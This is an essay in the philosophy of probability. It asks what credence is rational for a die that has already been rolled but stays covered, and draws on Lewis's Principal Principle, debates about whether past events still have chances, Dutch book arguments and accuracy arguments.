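# Probability without chance: rational credence in facts that are already determined

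## The covered die and the two meanings of probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Most textbook examples concern future events, such as the next roll of a die or tomorrow's weather. People also assign probabilities to matters that are already settled but unknown to them, such as which face a die is showing under a cup or whether a defendant was at the scene last March. Philosophers disagree about what a probability measures in these cases, and some people doubt that a reasonable person should use one at all.

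A correspondent named Paul asked about a covered die in *Does probability apply here?* (2009), an entry on Math Central, a question-and-answer site that the University of Regina supports. He accepted that a die he was about to roll had a 1/6 probability of landing six, then imagined rolling it and immediately cupping his hand over the result. He wrote that people still want to answer 1/6, but surely the answer is now 1 or 0, depending on what he has rolled. Yet most people would bet on a six at the same odds for a rolled die hidden under a cup as for one still in the shaker.

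Teachers of statistics use the puzzle in class. *Fun With Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties* (Pielke, 2011) describes a version from Paul Baer, who asks his students for the probability that a fair coin will land heads. They say 50%. He flips the coin, covers it on the back of his hand and asks again. When someone repeats "50%", he objects that the coin is either heads or it isn't. He then asks what odds they would give him on a bet that it is not heads, and the students who understand betting odds see the point. *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, by the statistician David Spiegelhalter in Scientific American, describes a variant in which he peeks at the coin before covering it. He asks for "your" probability of heads rather than "the" probability, and most people hesitate before grudgingly repeating 50–50. These are lecturers' anecdotes, and they show little more than that people are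 drawn both to repeating 50% and to saying that the outcome is already settled.

### The 0-or-1 argument

Written out in steps, Paul's objection runs as follows.

1. Either the die shows a six or it does not.
2. If it shows a six, the probability that it shows a six is 1.
3. If it does not, the probability that it shows a six is 0.
4. So the probability that it shows a six is 1 or 0, and one in six is wrong.

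The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. The first line is hard to deny when the die is at rest on a table. The remaining question is whether lines 2 and 3 are both true, which depends on what "probability" means in them.

Both lines would be true if we defined the probability of a statement as its truth value, 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. These values obey all the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) considers this definition and rejects it because a concept of probability must be able to take values between 0 and 1. This requirement, which the entry calls "non-triviality", applies to the concept as a whole, so it does not prove that the covered die has an intermediate probability. But it does mean that Paul needs more than a definition to support lines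 2 and 3. He needs a kind of probability that can be 1/6 before the roll but not after it.

Paul also has to keep his argument from proving too much, because the same reasoning applies to the next roll, which either will be a six or will not. If a statement about that roll is already true or false, he must reject the 1/6 he accepted for the unrolled die as well. Spiegelhalter makes a related remark about weather forecasts. A forecaster's 70% for rain has no true value to measure it against, because either it rains or it doesn't. Paul could reply that the future is open in a way that the past is not. But then "either it does or it doesn't" is not enough to support his argument, and he has to explain what changed when the die landed.

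### Chance, credence and long-run frequency

Ordinary English uses "probability" for at least three quantities, and the argument comes out differently for each.

Chance is objective single-case probability. A radium atom, for example, has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, insisted that an atom has such a chance whatever anyone thinks about it, and whether or not any similar atoms exist. Chances can also change over time, so an outcome can have one chance in the morning and another in the afternoon.

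Credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, again from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it will probably rain in Canberra this week might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. The number is usually interpreted through betting. A credence of 0.7 in rain means regarding 70 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. For a six under the cup, a credence of one in six means a fair price of just under 17 cents for the same kind of ticket. Actual bets measure credence only roughly, since some people dislike gambling and a dollar means more to a poor person than to a billionaire. One remedy is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

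A credence can be irrational. A gambler who feels lucky may really have a credence of 0.9 that the covered die shows a six. A rational credence fits the person's evidence, and the puzzle about the die is mainly about rational credence.

Frequency is a share of cases. If a die lands six 1,010 times in 6,000 rolls, the frequency of sixes in that series is about 0.168. The long-run frequency is the value at which the share settles, or would settle, as the series continues. Chance and frequency are usually close, but Lewis argued that they are not identical, because if every toss of a coin has the same chance of heads, and that chance is neither 0 nor 1, then there is some chance of getting any frequency of heads. Similarly, six independent rolls of a die, each with a 1/6 chance of landing six, produce exactly one six with probability 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or about 0.40, so in most runs of six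 rolls the frequency of sixes differs from the chance.

Read as statements about chance, lines 2 and 3 concern the physical world. Once the die has come to rest on a six, there is no chance left that it landed on anything else. Many philosophers would agree. On Lewis's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* notes, the chance of a past event is always 1. But then the conclusion is also about chance, and it affects what Paul should believe or bet only if a further premise connects chance to credence. Lewis's own connecting rule is the Principal Principle. Roughly, people who are sure of the chance should set their credence equal to it, and people who are unsure should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. Paul is sure only that the chance is 1 or 0, so his weighted average can fall anywhere between them.

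If lines 2 and 3 describe people's actual credences, they are false, since someone who has not looked under the cup is usually not certain of a six even when a six is there. If they set a standard for rational credence, they imply that people should be certain of the truth even when they have no evidence of it. Perhaps somebody can defend that standard, but it does not follow from the fact that the die has landed.

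A frequency depends on the series of rolls used to calculate it. In a series of only this one roll, the frequency of sixes is 0 or 1 however fair the die is, which critics of frequency theories call the problem of the single case. In a series that includes thousands of other rolls of the same die, the frequency is close to 1/6, but that figure describes the whole series. Richard von Mises, who built the best-known frequency theory, therefore held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By that standard, Paul's "1 or 0" for his covered roll is meaningless, and so are the 1/6 he objects to and the 1/6 he accepted before the roll.

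### Carnap's two concepts and Lewis's revision

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did more than anyone else to establish the distinction between two kinds of probability. He drew it in a 1945 paper and explained it again, using dice, in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955). He used "statistical probability" to mean an actual or potential relative frequency. Suppose a physicist examines a new die, finds it a perfect and homogeneous cube, and gives the ace a probability of 1/6. The physicist means that a long enough series of throws would produce aces one time in six. This would remain true of the die even if someone destroyed it before the first throw.

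Inductive probability is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. A hypothesis has inductive probability 1/6 on certain evidence if it would be reasonable for a person with that evidence, and no other relevant knowledge, to believe it to degree 1/6. The hypothesis can be any statement about unknown facts, and those facts need not lie in the future. Carnap's examples include tomorrow's weather, the unobserved cause of something already observed, and a juror's opinion that one witness rather than another has lied.

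Carnap showed how much the two meanings of probability can differ by giving three observers different evidence about one die. The first knows only that it is a regular cube. The second also knows that it is heavily loaded in favor of one face, but not which one. The third knows that the load favors the ace. For the third observer, the inductive probability of an ace on the next throw is above 1/6. For the first it is 1/6, and it is also 1/6 for the second, because nothing in that observer's evidence favors one face over another. Yet predicting that the six faces will come up equally often would contradict what the second observer knows. Since the die is the same for all three, the inductive probabilities cannot be properties of the die.

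According to Carnap, the older writers on probability, from Jacob Bernoulli to Laplace, mostly had the inductive concept in mind. Von Mises and others proposed frequency theories in the 1920s and believed they were only defining the old concept more exactly. John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys then revived the inductive concept and rejected the statistical one. Carnap thought both concepts were legitimate and that each camp was mistaken about the other's.

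Lewis kept Carnap's division of probability into two concepts but changed both. He replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and long-run relative frequency with chance, understood as making sense in the single case. The second change matters more for the covered die. A long-run frequency doesn't depend on whether one particular roll has happened yet, so on Carnap's scheme the statistical probability of a six stays the same after Paul's die lands. But single-case chance can differ before and after the roll, and Paul's objection has force only if we have a concept like that.

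Some writers would do without objective chance. The essay *Probability is in the Mind* imagines a robot that can predict a coin flip with 90% accuracy by watching the machine that flips the coin. It argues that the robot and an ordinary spectator only have different partial information, and that there is no "real probability" for them to disagree about. Spiegelhalter comes close to this view for the everyday world, though he sets quantum physics aside and allows that thrown dice and roulette wheels behave regularly enough to justify a "pseudo-objective" probability.

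*Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014) defends an objective reading of probability against an example much like Paul's. The probability of a six seems to be 1/6 "for me" but 0 or 1 for Alice, who tracks the die with a fast camera until it stops. The paper answers that a probability exists only once someone has specified both the event and the conditions of observation, so the two numbers belong to differently specified events and do not conflict. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) also treats probability as objective but, like the 2014 paper, still gives the observer a role, granting that whether someone classes a system as probabilistic or deterministic depends on what that person knows.

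### How credences respond to evidence

If rational credences fit the evidence, they have to change when the evidence does. The standard account of the change starts from conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

A person with a credence of 1/6 in each face of the covered die also has a credence of 1/6 that it shows both a six and an even number, since six is even. Their credence in an even number is 3/6, so their credence in a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. They have this conditional credence before learning anything, whichever face is up.

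Under the rule of conditionalization, a person who learns E should set their new credence in A to their old credence in A given E. If the person becomes certain that the number is even, and learns nothing more, their credence in a six goes from 1/6 to 1/3. So do their credences in a two and a four, while their credences in the odd faces drop to 0. The credences in the even faces keep their old proportions to one another and now sum to 1. If the person then lifts the cup and sees a six, the same division gives (1/3) / (1/3) = 1, the value that Paul thought correct from the start.

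Conditional probability is defined mathematically, but conditionalization is a claim about rationality that can be disputed. Lewis assumed only that it is one reasonable way to learn from experience and left open whether it is the only one. Orthodox Bayesians, following the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, require only that a rational person obey the probability axioms and conditionalize. The gambler who starts with a credence of 0.9 in a six and spreads the rest over the other faces can satisfy both requirements, so the reason for starting at one in six must come from something else.

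### Three ways a fact can be determined

The result of the covered die is already determined because the die has been rolled, though one has to look to find out which face is up. It could have landed otherwise, but nothing anyone does now will change the result. People tend to think of the past in general as definite and fixed in this way.

A fact may also be determined because the past and the laws of nature entail it. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this thesis from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism holds that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas under determinism people's actions are among the causes of what happens. A deterministic system can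 also be so sensitive to its starting conditions that no finite creature could predict its behavior.

If determinism is true, the result of a die still in the shaker is already settled, and Paul's contrast between before and after starts to seem doubtful. His reasoning for giving a result under the cup a probability of 1 or 0 should also apply in the shaker. Emery illustrates the intuition behind this with a horse race in *Chance and Determinism*. If it is already determined that Always Dreaming will win the Kentucky Derby, it seems to make no sense to add that Classic Empire has a 1/2 chance of winning. She also reports that philosophers increasingly reject this intuition.

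Finally, logic can determine a fact. A digit of pi that nobody has computed still has a definite value, which follows from the definition of pi. No event made it so, and it could not have been different. A person who wants to know the digit needs only enough calculation, not a new observation. This makes the ignorance harder to describe, because in some sense the person already has all the evidence there is. The 0-or-1 argument is also stronger here than it is for the die. In the version of probability theory that assigns numbers to sentences, one axiom gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If mathematical truths count as logical truths, assigning one in ten to a particular value of the uncomputed digit breaks this axiom, whereas assigning one in six to a six under the cup breaks none.

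## What happens to the chance of a six once the die has landed

Paul's objection depends on a kind of probability that changes when the die lands, and Lewis thought that chance changes in this way. Other philosophers disagree, and at least one holds that the chance of a past outcome never changes. On that view, the chance of a six under the cup is still 1/6.

### Lewis's questions about a coin

Lewis based his theory of chance on a questionnaire about a coin due to be tossed at noon that day. He expected readers to agree about how strongly to believe in an outcome, given their opinions about its chance, and he used that agreement as evidence.

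In the first question, a person is sure that the coin has a 50% chance of heads and knows nothing else that matters. Their credence in heads should be 50%. In the second, the person remains sure that the chance this time is 50% despite evidence that seems to favor heads: the coin has a displaced center of mass, it has fallen heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it have fallen heads about 90% of the time in thousands of tosses. Lewis's answer is still 50%, because such evidence is relevant to the result only through the chance, and the person has already made up their mind about the chance. Lewis granted that perhaps nobody could reasonably stay so sure, but he thought this beside the point, since one can still ask what a stubborn opinion about chance commits a person to.

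The third question is set in the afternoon, after the toss. The person is as sure as ever that the chance of heads was 50% just before noon, but now has evidence about the result. They may know that the coin landed heads, or a fairly reliable witness may have told them so, or the witness may have told them that the noon toss was one of ten, nine of which landed heads. Their credence in heads should now be close to 100%.

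In the last question the person has no such evidence but is unsure about the coin. They have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

Lewis's questionnaire omits the case in which the coin has landed but the person has heard nothing about the result, which is the situation with the covered die. Between the first question and the third, Lewis changed both the time and the evidence, so his answers do not show which change made the difference.

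### The Principal Principle

Lewis combined his answers in the Principal Principle. Its exact form is:

C(A|XE) = x.

A is a proposition about an outcome, such as that the die lands six. X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. E is any further information that is compatible with X and admissible at t. C is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief a reasonable person could have before any evidence. So if X is that the chance of a six is 1/6, a reasonable initial credence in a six, given X and E, is also 1/6. A person's actual credences then come from conditionalizing C on everything they have learned.

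C must stand for a person's initial credences. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows that the rule breaks down if C stands for current credences. Someone who has seen the die land six, and who knows that the chance beforehand was 1/6, would need a credence of both 1 and 1/6 in a six. Lewis himself used the faulty version in a later paper.

Lewis counted evidence as admissible if its "impact on credence about outcomes comes entirely by way of credence about the chances". He compared it to a suspect's fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing once it is settled that the suspect fired the gun. He had no further definition, but he pointed out that the principle is empty if nothing is admissible and inconsistent if everything is. He thought two kinds of information were generally admissible. One is information about how chances depend on circumstances, for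 instance that any coin with a certain structure would be fair. The other is historical information, which covers all particular facts up to time t, however hard they are to discover.

### How chances change with time

Lewis used a labyrinth to illustrate why the principle specifies a time. Someone enters at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each branch to choose a direction. At the entrance, they have a 42% chance of reaching the center by noon. By 11:30 they have strayed into a region from which the center is hard to reach, and the chance has fallen to 26%. After luckier tosses, it is 78% at 11:45. They reach the center at 11:49, and from then on their chance of reaching it by noon is 100%.

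Admissibility changes along with the chances. At 11:00, the information that the chance will be 26% at 11:30 is inadmissible because it reveals that the first half hour will go badly.

Lewis also derived a rule that the chance of an outcome at a later time is its earlier chance conditional on everything that has happened in between. Suppose a fair die lands on four. The chance of a six was 1/6 before the roll, and the earlier chance of a six given a four was 0, so the chance of a six is now 0. Someone who conditionalizes updates their credences in the same way, but only on what they have learned. Their credence in a six therefore usually changes along with the chance if the die is uncovered, but if it is under a cup, their credence doesn't change until someone lifts the cup.

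People often keep talking about a chance after the outcome is settled. Long after 11:49, a friend might say that the walker's chance of reaching the center was 42%, or even that it is 42%. Lewis thought such remarks refer to an unstated time, usually the start of the process. On this reading, a player who looks at the cup and says "the chance of a six is one in six" may be saying something true about the moment before the roll.

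### Why past chances would have to be 0 or 1

It is intuitive that the chance of reaching the center of the labyrinth is 100% once you are there, but Lewis also had an argument for it. Suppose the die has landed six. Let A be the proposition that it landed six, t a time after it landed, and X the proposition that the chance of A at t is x.

1. A is about something that happened before t, so it is historical information, and historical information is admissible at t.
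2. The Principal Principle therefore lets A itself take the place of E. If X and A are compatible, C(A|XA) = x.
3. Credence in A given A is 1, whatever else one adds that is compatible with A. So C(A|XA) = 1.
4. Therefore x = 1.

So if A is true, its present chance cannot be below 1. Lewis concluded that "what's past is no longer chancy." If the die shows a six, the chance of a six is now 1, unless it has no chance value at all. If the die shows another face, the same reasoning gives "it did not land six" a chance of 1, so the chance of a six is 0.

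He pictured the result as a tree, with one trunk for the past and many branches for the possible futures. He did not try to explain what makes the past fixed and the future open. He said historical information is admissible only "as a rule". If the past included a seer, or a time traveler who had already watched tomorrow's coin tosses, it would contain records of the future, and some of those might be inadmissible.

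Steps 3 and 4 are arithmetic, and step 2 only applies the principle. Anyone who accepts the principle and still wants to say the covered die has a 1/6 chance of being a six has to reject step 1.

### Is a result admissible evidence about itself?

In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Carl Hoefer (2007) accepts the Principal Principle and thinks that Lewis's informal account of admissibility was almost exactly right, but he argues that historical information is often inadmissible under that account. He considers a coin that he flipped at noon yesterday and that landed tails. That result is the strongest possible evidence against heads, but it is inadmissible by Lewis's own account because it is not evidence about the chance of heads. The result of a toss therefore cannot take the place of E, and the derivation fails.

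If so, the principle gives no reason to think that the chance changed when the coin landed. Hoefer prefers to say that the flip was a chance event with two possible outcomes, and that the chance of heads was and still is 1/2. His credence in heads is 0 because he knows the coin landed tails. If a reliable crystal ball showed him that tomorrow's toss would land tails, his credence in heads would again be 0, but the chance would still be 1/2. People have a great deal of inadmissible information about past chance events and very little about future ones, and Hoefer thinks this difference is enough to explain why the past seems special.

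Hoefer also supplies the case missing from the questionnaire, a bet on a coin toss he made yesterday, whose result he wrote on a slip of paper. He says the coin was fair, and the other person believes him. That person can rationally bet on either side, but would be foolish to let Hoefer choose the side. The slip of paper plays the same role as Paul's hand. Hoefer acknowledges that Lewis reached the same conclusions about what to believe, in a roundabout way, and suggests that we "avoid the detour".

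In *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, Antony Eagle (2012) defends Lewis's conclusion but doubts that this part of the dispute can be resolved. He says Lewis would deny that news of a result bypasses the chances. If past chances are 0 or 1, then learning that the coin fell tails is learning that the chance of tails is now 1, so the news is admissible. If past chances stay at 1/2, the news is inadmissible, as Hoefer holds. Each side's verdict on admissibility follows from its view of chance, and nobody understands admissibility well enough independently of those views to decide between them.

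A formal test for admissibility runs into the same problem, because we have to know the chance before we can run the test. Suppose we call E admissible if, once the chance of A is given, adding E makes no difference to credence in A. Take "the die landed six" as both A and E. If the present chance of a six is 1/6, adding E raises the credence from 1/6 to 1, so E is inadmissible. If the present chance is 1, adding E changes nothing, so E is admissible. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal Consistency of the Principal Principle Revisited*, also note problematic consequences of tying admissibility to probabilistic independence.

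Meacham found an exact definition of admissible evidence that fits Lewis's system. In that system, a complete history of the world up to some time and a complete theory of chance together fix the chances. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it never rules out some of the ways the world could continue from such a history while leaving others open. All information about the past is therefore admissible. But the definition relies on complete histories up to a time, which include the result of every past toss, so Hoefer has no reason to accept it.

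### Physical theories that look both ways in time

Meacham (2005) argues in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* that Lewis's picture of chance does not fit the chances physicists use. In standard quantum mechanics, the chance of a measurement result depends on the state of the system beforehand. Aharonov, Bergmann and Lebowitz developed a version in which the chance of a result depends on both an earlier and a later measurement. To fix this chance in Lewis's way, we need a history that runs up to the later measurement. That history already includes the result, so Lewis has to give the result a chance of 0 or 1, whereas the physical theory gives it a chance between 0 and 1.

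Statistical mechanics raises the same difficulty. It explains the behavior of heat using probabilities for how particles are arranged, and it gives a probability for the temperature at one time given the temperatures at an earlier and a later time. This probability is generally neither 0 nor 1, and it generally changes if we add the temperature at another time. Meacham argues that these probabilities must be chances if they are to explain why ice melts in hot water. Lewis knew that his account might not suit physics. He continued to assume that past and future never get mixed up, though he wrote that an open-minded physicist ought to do better.

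Meacham therefore proposes to drop two parts of the theory, the requirement that chances depend on a history up to a time and the claim that the past is not chancy. A chance is then relative to whatever proposition G the physical theory uses to assign it, and the link to credence is simpler:

C(A|G) = the chance of A relative to G.

Conditionalization accounts for any further evidence, so no admissibility clause is needed. Suppose someone knows everything about a small world except the results of three fair coin flips. They should have a credence of 1/8 in each of the eight possible sequences. If they learn the first result and conditionalize on it, four sequences remain, with a credence of 1/4 in each.

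On this proposal, the question "What is the chance of a six now?" is incomplete. The chance could be 1/6 relative to a description of the die and the throw that omits the result, but it is 0 or 1 relative to a history that includes the result. Both answers can be correct, and neither is tied to a particular time.

### Chance as a summary of past causes

Eagle replies that not every probability in physics is a chance, and he tries to establish what is special about chance without relying on admissibility. In his example, two weather forecasters, Alice and Bob, both have a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be sunny. Alice knows that the chance is 0.5, but Bob doesn't know what the chance is. When they learn that the last ten days were sunny, Bob becomes much more confident of sun. Alice's credence stays the same, even though the weather on one day affects the weather on the next. Drawing on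 the philosopher James Joyce, Eagle proposes that this is because the chance already reflects everything in the past that is causally relevant to tomorrow's weather.

The laws of nature supply an original chance function. The chances at a given time then come from conditionalizing that function on the causally relevant events that have happened by that time. Once the die has landed six, that outcome is one of those events. The chance of a six given a six is 1, so the chance of a six is now 1 and stays 1 whatever happens later.

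The forecaster example alone does not prove this much. Alice knows enough that evidence about the causes of tomorrow's weather would not change her forecast, but tomorrow's weather has not happened yet. Learning the die's earlier rolls would likewise not change a standing chance of 1/6. Eagle adds that an outcome is relevant to itself, but Hoefer need not accept this, since events do not ordinarily cause themselves.

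The argument is stronger if we consider what happens next. Which face is up affects what people will see when someone lifts the cup and who will collect the bet. If a six is there, the chance that people will see a six is close to 1. A single chance function cannot assign that chance and also a chance of only 1/6 that a six is there, because people can hardly see a six unless there is one. Hoefer could answer that these chances belong to two different setups, one that starts with rolling the die and one that starts with lifting the cup from a die that already shows a six. That seems consistent, but then he needs more than one chance function to describe the same die.

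Eagle's second argument starts from the claim that an outcome has some chance of happening exactly when it can happen, which would explain why "it can happen, but it has no chance of happening" sounds contradictory. We can sensibly ask whether a coin could have landed heads yesterday, but "can this coin land heads yesterday?" is barely English, because in asking it we take for granted whatever actually happened. If a die has landed on a two, it cannot now have landed on a six, and therefore has no chance of having done so.

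However, what counts as something that "can" happen depends on the conversation, and Eagle accepts that what "chance" refers to does too. He allows physicists who ask why the universe began as it did to speak of the chance of its initial state, though that state was never in the future. He therefore claims only that in most conversations about the actual world, "chance" refers to a function that gives past events a value of 0 or 1. This claim is weaker than the rule Lewis derived, and it means that part of the disagreement with Hoefer is about words.

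Hoefer also objects that time-dependent chances make little sense unless the present really moves and turns an open future into a fixed past. Many philosophers and physicists reject that picture of time, but the everyday view of chance does not obviously rely on it. Hansu (2021), in *Time Dependence of Chance*, asks whether he still has any chance of meeting a deadline that he missed yesterday, and one can answer no without a theory of time. Eagle compares chance to fragility. A vase can be fragile at one time and broken at another, and everyone has to accept that things have properties at some times and not at others.

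Eagle accepts some exceptions. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while stepping into a time machine bound for the distant past. The coin lands in the past, but the toss that causes it to land happens now, and Eagle agrees that this past outcome has a chance between 0 and 1. He would say the same of quantum events if later states can influence earlier ones, as some physicists and philosophers have suggested. Cusbert makes this the general rule in *The arrow of chance*, arguing that the past can be chancy but an outcome's causal history cannot. An ordinary die's result comes after all its causes, so these exceptions do not support a chance of 1/6 once the die has landed.

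### Chance for someone who cannot see the die

Lewis's "chance at time t" needs revision because, in relativity theory, no single present moment extends across the universe. Healey (2026), in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, offers a revision that neither Lewis nor Hoefer considered, replacing the time with a location in space and time. Information is admissible at that location only if it concerns events from which a signal traveling no faster than light could have arrived. This alone would not restore the covered die's 1/6, since the die is inches away. Eagle had already remarked that because his own account is about causes, it can be adapted to relativity in much the same way.

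But Healey goes further and makes objective probability relative to what he calls an agent-situation, a region that someone might occupy together with the physical conditions that determine what anyone there could find out. If something blocks access to a past event, information about that event is inadmissible too. His example is a gas whose molecules all had exact positions and speeds a moment ago, which nobody can record. He thinks this is why the probabilities of classical statistical mechanics are objective even though the past contains enough information to predict what the gas will do.

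Healey does not discuss dice, but if a cup counts as a barrier, the objective probability of a six would still be 1/6 for anyone sitting at the table and would be 0 or 1 for an insect under the cup. The students who repeat "50%" about a covered coin would then be right, even if they are talking about objective probability. The difficulty is that people can lift a cup, whereas they cannot track every molecule of a gas. Eagle made a similar objection to the idea that probabilities in poker are chances because the players are in no position to know the order of the cards. A player could find out the order by seizing the deck and looking through it, even though that would be cheating.

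### What this means for Paul's die

If Lewis and Eagle are right, Paul was right that the chance of a six changed when the die landed. It went from 1/6 to either 1 or 0, though he cannot tell which without looking. If Hoefer is right, the chance is 1/6 before the roll, while the die is under the cup, and after everyone has seen the result. I don't expect a closer look at the die to settle this, since the two sides can agree on every physical fact about the die and the roll.

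Neither answer is enough to determine how confident Paul should be. Meacham gives the example of someone considering a coin toss that took place in 1900, before they were born. They know that the chance of heads just before the toss was 1/2, and they have no evidence about the result. Like Paul, they know only that the present chance is 0 or 1 on Lewis's view, so they could not get a credence from a rule that used the present chance alone. Hoefer's standing chance of 1/6 is not enough either, because it is also the chance for someone who has lifted the cup and is looking at a six, and that person's credence should not be 1/6.

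## Why one in six is the rational credence for the covered die

Paul can apply the Principal Principle to the chance of a six just before the roll or to its present chance. The earlier chance gives him a credence of 1/6, but the present one gives him no guidance.

### Using the chance before the roll

Let t be the moment before the die leaves Paul's hand. X is the proposition that the chance of a six at t is 1/6, and E is everything else he knows. If E is admissible at t, then C(six|XE) = 1/6. Paul is certain of X and E, so his actual credence in a six should also be 1/6.

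He can apply the principle after t because, as Meacham argues, what matters is the evidence a person has, not when they hold the credence. A friend who walks in after the die has landed and hears only that the roll was fair should also have a credence of 1/6. She had no opinion about this roll before it happened, so she cannot be carrying over an earlier credence.

The doubtful step is the admissibility of E. Paul now knows that the die has landed, which is a fact about a time later than t, so Lewis's rule about historical information does not cover it. But Lewis allowed that there might be other kinds of admissible information, and this news fits his general description of admissible evidence. Someone who was already certain that the die would land on one of its six faces learns nothing about which face from hearing that it has landed. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of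 conditional probability, gives the same result:

C(six | X and landed) = C(landed | X and six) × C(six | X) / C(landed | X) = (1 × 1/6) / 1 = 1/6.

The calculation changes slightly if the die might not have landed. If there was a 1% chance that it would roll down a drain, the chance of a six before the roll was 0.99/6, or 0.165. Learning that it landed safely then raises the credence to 0.165/0.99, which is 1/6. Strictly speaking, this information is inadmissible, because it rules out one way of not getting a six. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) states a version of the principle that handles such cases without an admissibility clause, using an "ur-chance" function similar to the original chance function in Eagle's account. Under this version, a person's credence given some evidence should equal the ur-chance given the same evidence. The ur-chance of a six, given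 a fair die, an ordinary throw and a safe landing, is 1/6 with or without the drain.

Paul also heard the die rattle and saw his hand come down over it. Meacham concedes that real people looking back on a toss have some evidence that his strict definition makes inadmissible, but he adds that such evidence does no harm if it is independent of the outcome. The rattle meets this condition because a six sounds like any other roll. But if Paul covered the die only when it landed high, seeing his hand over it would be evidence about the face, and 1/6 would be the wrong credence.

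### Using the present chance

Let Y be the proposition that the chance of a six is now 1. On Lewis's view, if Y is false, the chance is now 0. The Principal Principle then gives:

Cr(six) = Cr(Y) × 1 + (1 − Cr(Y)) × 0 = Cr(Y).

Any credence from 0 to 1 satisfies this equation. The gambler with a credence of 0.9 in a six satisfies it by also having a credence of 0.9 that the present chance of a six is 1.

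The two applications do not conflict. If Paul's credence in a six is 1/6, the equation requires his credence that the present chance of a six is 1 to be 1/6 as well. But he must first get the 1/6 from a source other than the equation.

### What a ticket is worth after the roll

Before the roll, a ticket that pays $6 for a six is worth $1 to Paul. If he covers the die, learns nothing about the result, and now considers 60 cents a fair price, his credence has fallen from 1/6 to 1/10 for no reason.

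A bookmaker who knew that Paul planned to change his mind in this way could sell him the ticket for $1 before the roll and buy it back for 60 cents afterward. Paul would lose 40 cents whichever face was up. If he planned to raise his price to $1.50 instead, the bookmaker could buy a ticket from him for $1 and sell it back for $1.50.

Someone who took the 0-or-1 argument literally might plan to toss a coin as soon as the die landed, since he cannot see the die, and become certain of a six on heads and of another face on tails. Before the roll, the bookmaker offers him two trades involving a ticket that pays $6 if the die lands on six. He would sell the ticket for $1 if the coin lands heads, or buy it for $1 if the coin lands tails. He thinks both trades are fair because the coin has nothing to do with the die. If the coin lands heads, he becomes certain that the ticket will win and pays $6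 to get it back, losing $5. If it lands tails, he becomes certain that the ticket will lose and gives it up for nothing, losing $1.

The bookmaker needs to know the plan, because if Paul's prices drift unpredictably, nobody can be sure which side to take. These trades also don't single out 1/6. The gambler whose credence is 0.9 both before and after the roll is safe from them, even though he overpays for his tickets. The argument shows only that a credence should not change when the die lands and the person learns nothing about the result. This still counts against Paul, because he accepted 1/6 for the die he was about to roll.

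The loss comes from a plan to value the same ticket at two different prices without expecting any evidence in between. Such a plan seems faulty even if no one offers the bets, which is a reply to another possible objection, that losing money is a practical failing and has little to do with what to believe.

### How far each credence is from the truth

Accuracy arguments judge credences by their distance from the truth, without involving money. The Brier score for a credence in a six is (1 − credence)² if the die shows a six and credence² if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the expected scores below, a six has a weight of 1/6 and the other faces have a combined weight of 5/6.

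| Credence in a six | Penalty if it is a six | Penalty if it is not | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6 | 25/36 | 1/36 | 5/36, about 0.139 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6, about 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6, about 0.833 |

For any credence q, the expected penalty is 5/36 + (q − 1/6)², so it is lowest when q is 1/6. *Predicating Predictivity* (2019) likewise concludes that forecasters should match the true probabilities rather than try to predict each outcome exactly.

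The result depends on squaring the distance. If the penalty were the plain distance between credence and truth, a credence of 0 would have an expected penalty of 1/6, lower than the 5/18 expected for a credence of 1/6. The same calculation would give the same result for every other face, although Paul is certain that the die shows one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a similar example with three possibilities and notes that one well-known defense of the Brier score excludes plain distance without giving a reason. When squared distances are added up over all six faces, credences of 1/6 incur a total penalty of 5/6 whichever face is up, while credences of 0 incur a penalty of 1. This comparison uses no probabilities, so it counts against having a credence of 0 in every face whatever one thinks about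 the die.

The table's last column, however, already assumes that a six has a probability of 1/6. The gambler would use weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, and so would expect a penalty of 0.09 for his own credence and about 0.63 for Paul's. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* points out that forecasters always expect to be well calibrated, meaning that they expect events they rate 95% likely to happen 95% of the time. It therefore recommends comparing the score a forecaster expected with the score they got.

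Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of credence, concluded that if someone is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, their best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is generally the proportion that are. The same reasoning applies to covered dice. Imagine 6,000 dice under 6,000 identical cups, with 1,010 of them showing sixes. Paul cannot tell the cups apart, so he has the same credence q in a six for each. If f is the proportion of sixes, his average penalty is f(1 − f) + (q − f)². This is about 0.140 for a credence of 1/6, 0.168 for a credence of 0 and 0.832 for a credence of 1. The gambler expected an average penalty of 0.09 but gets 0.675.

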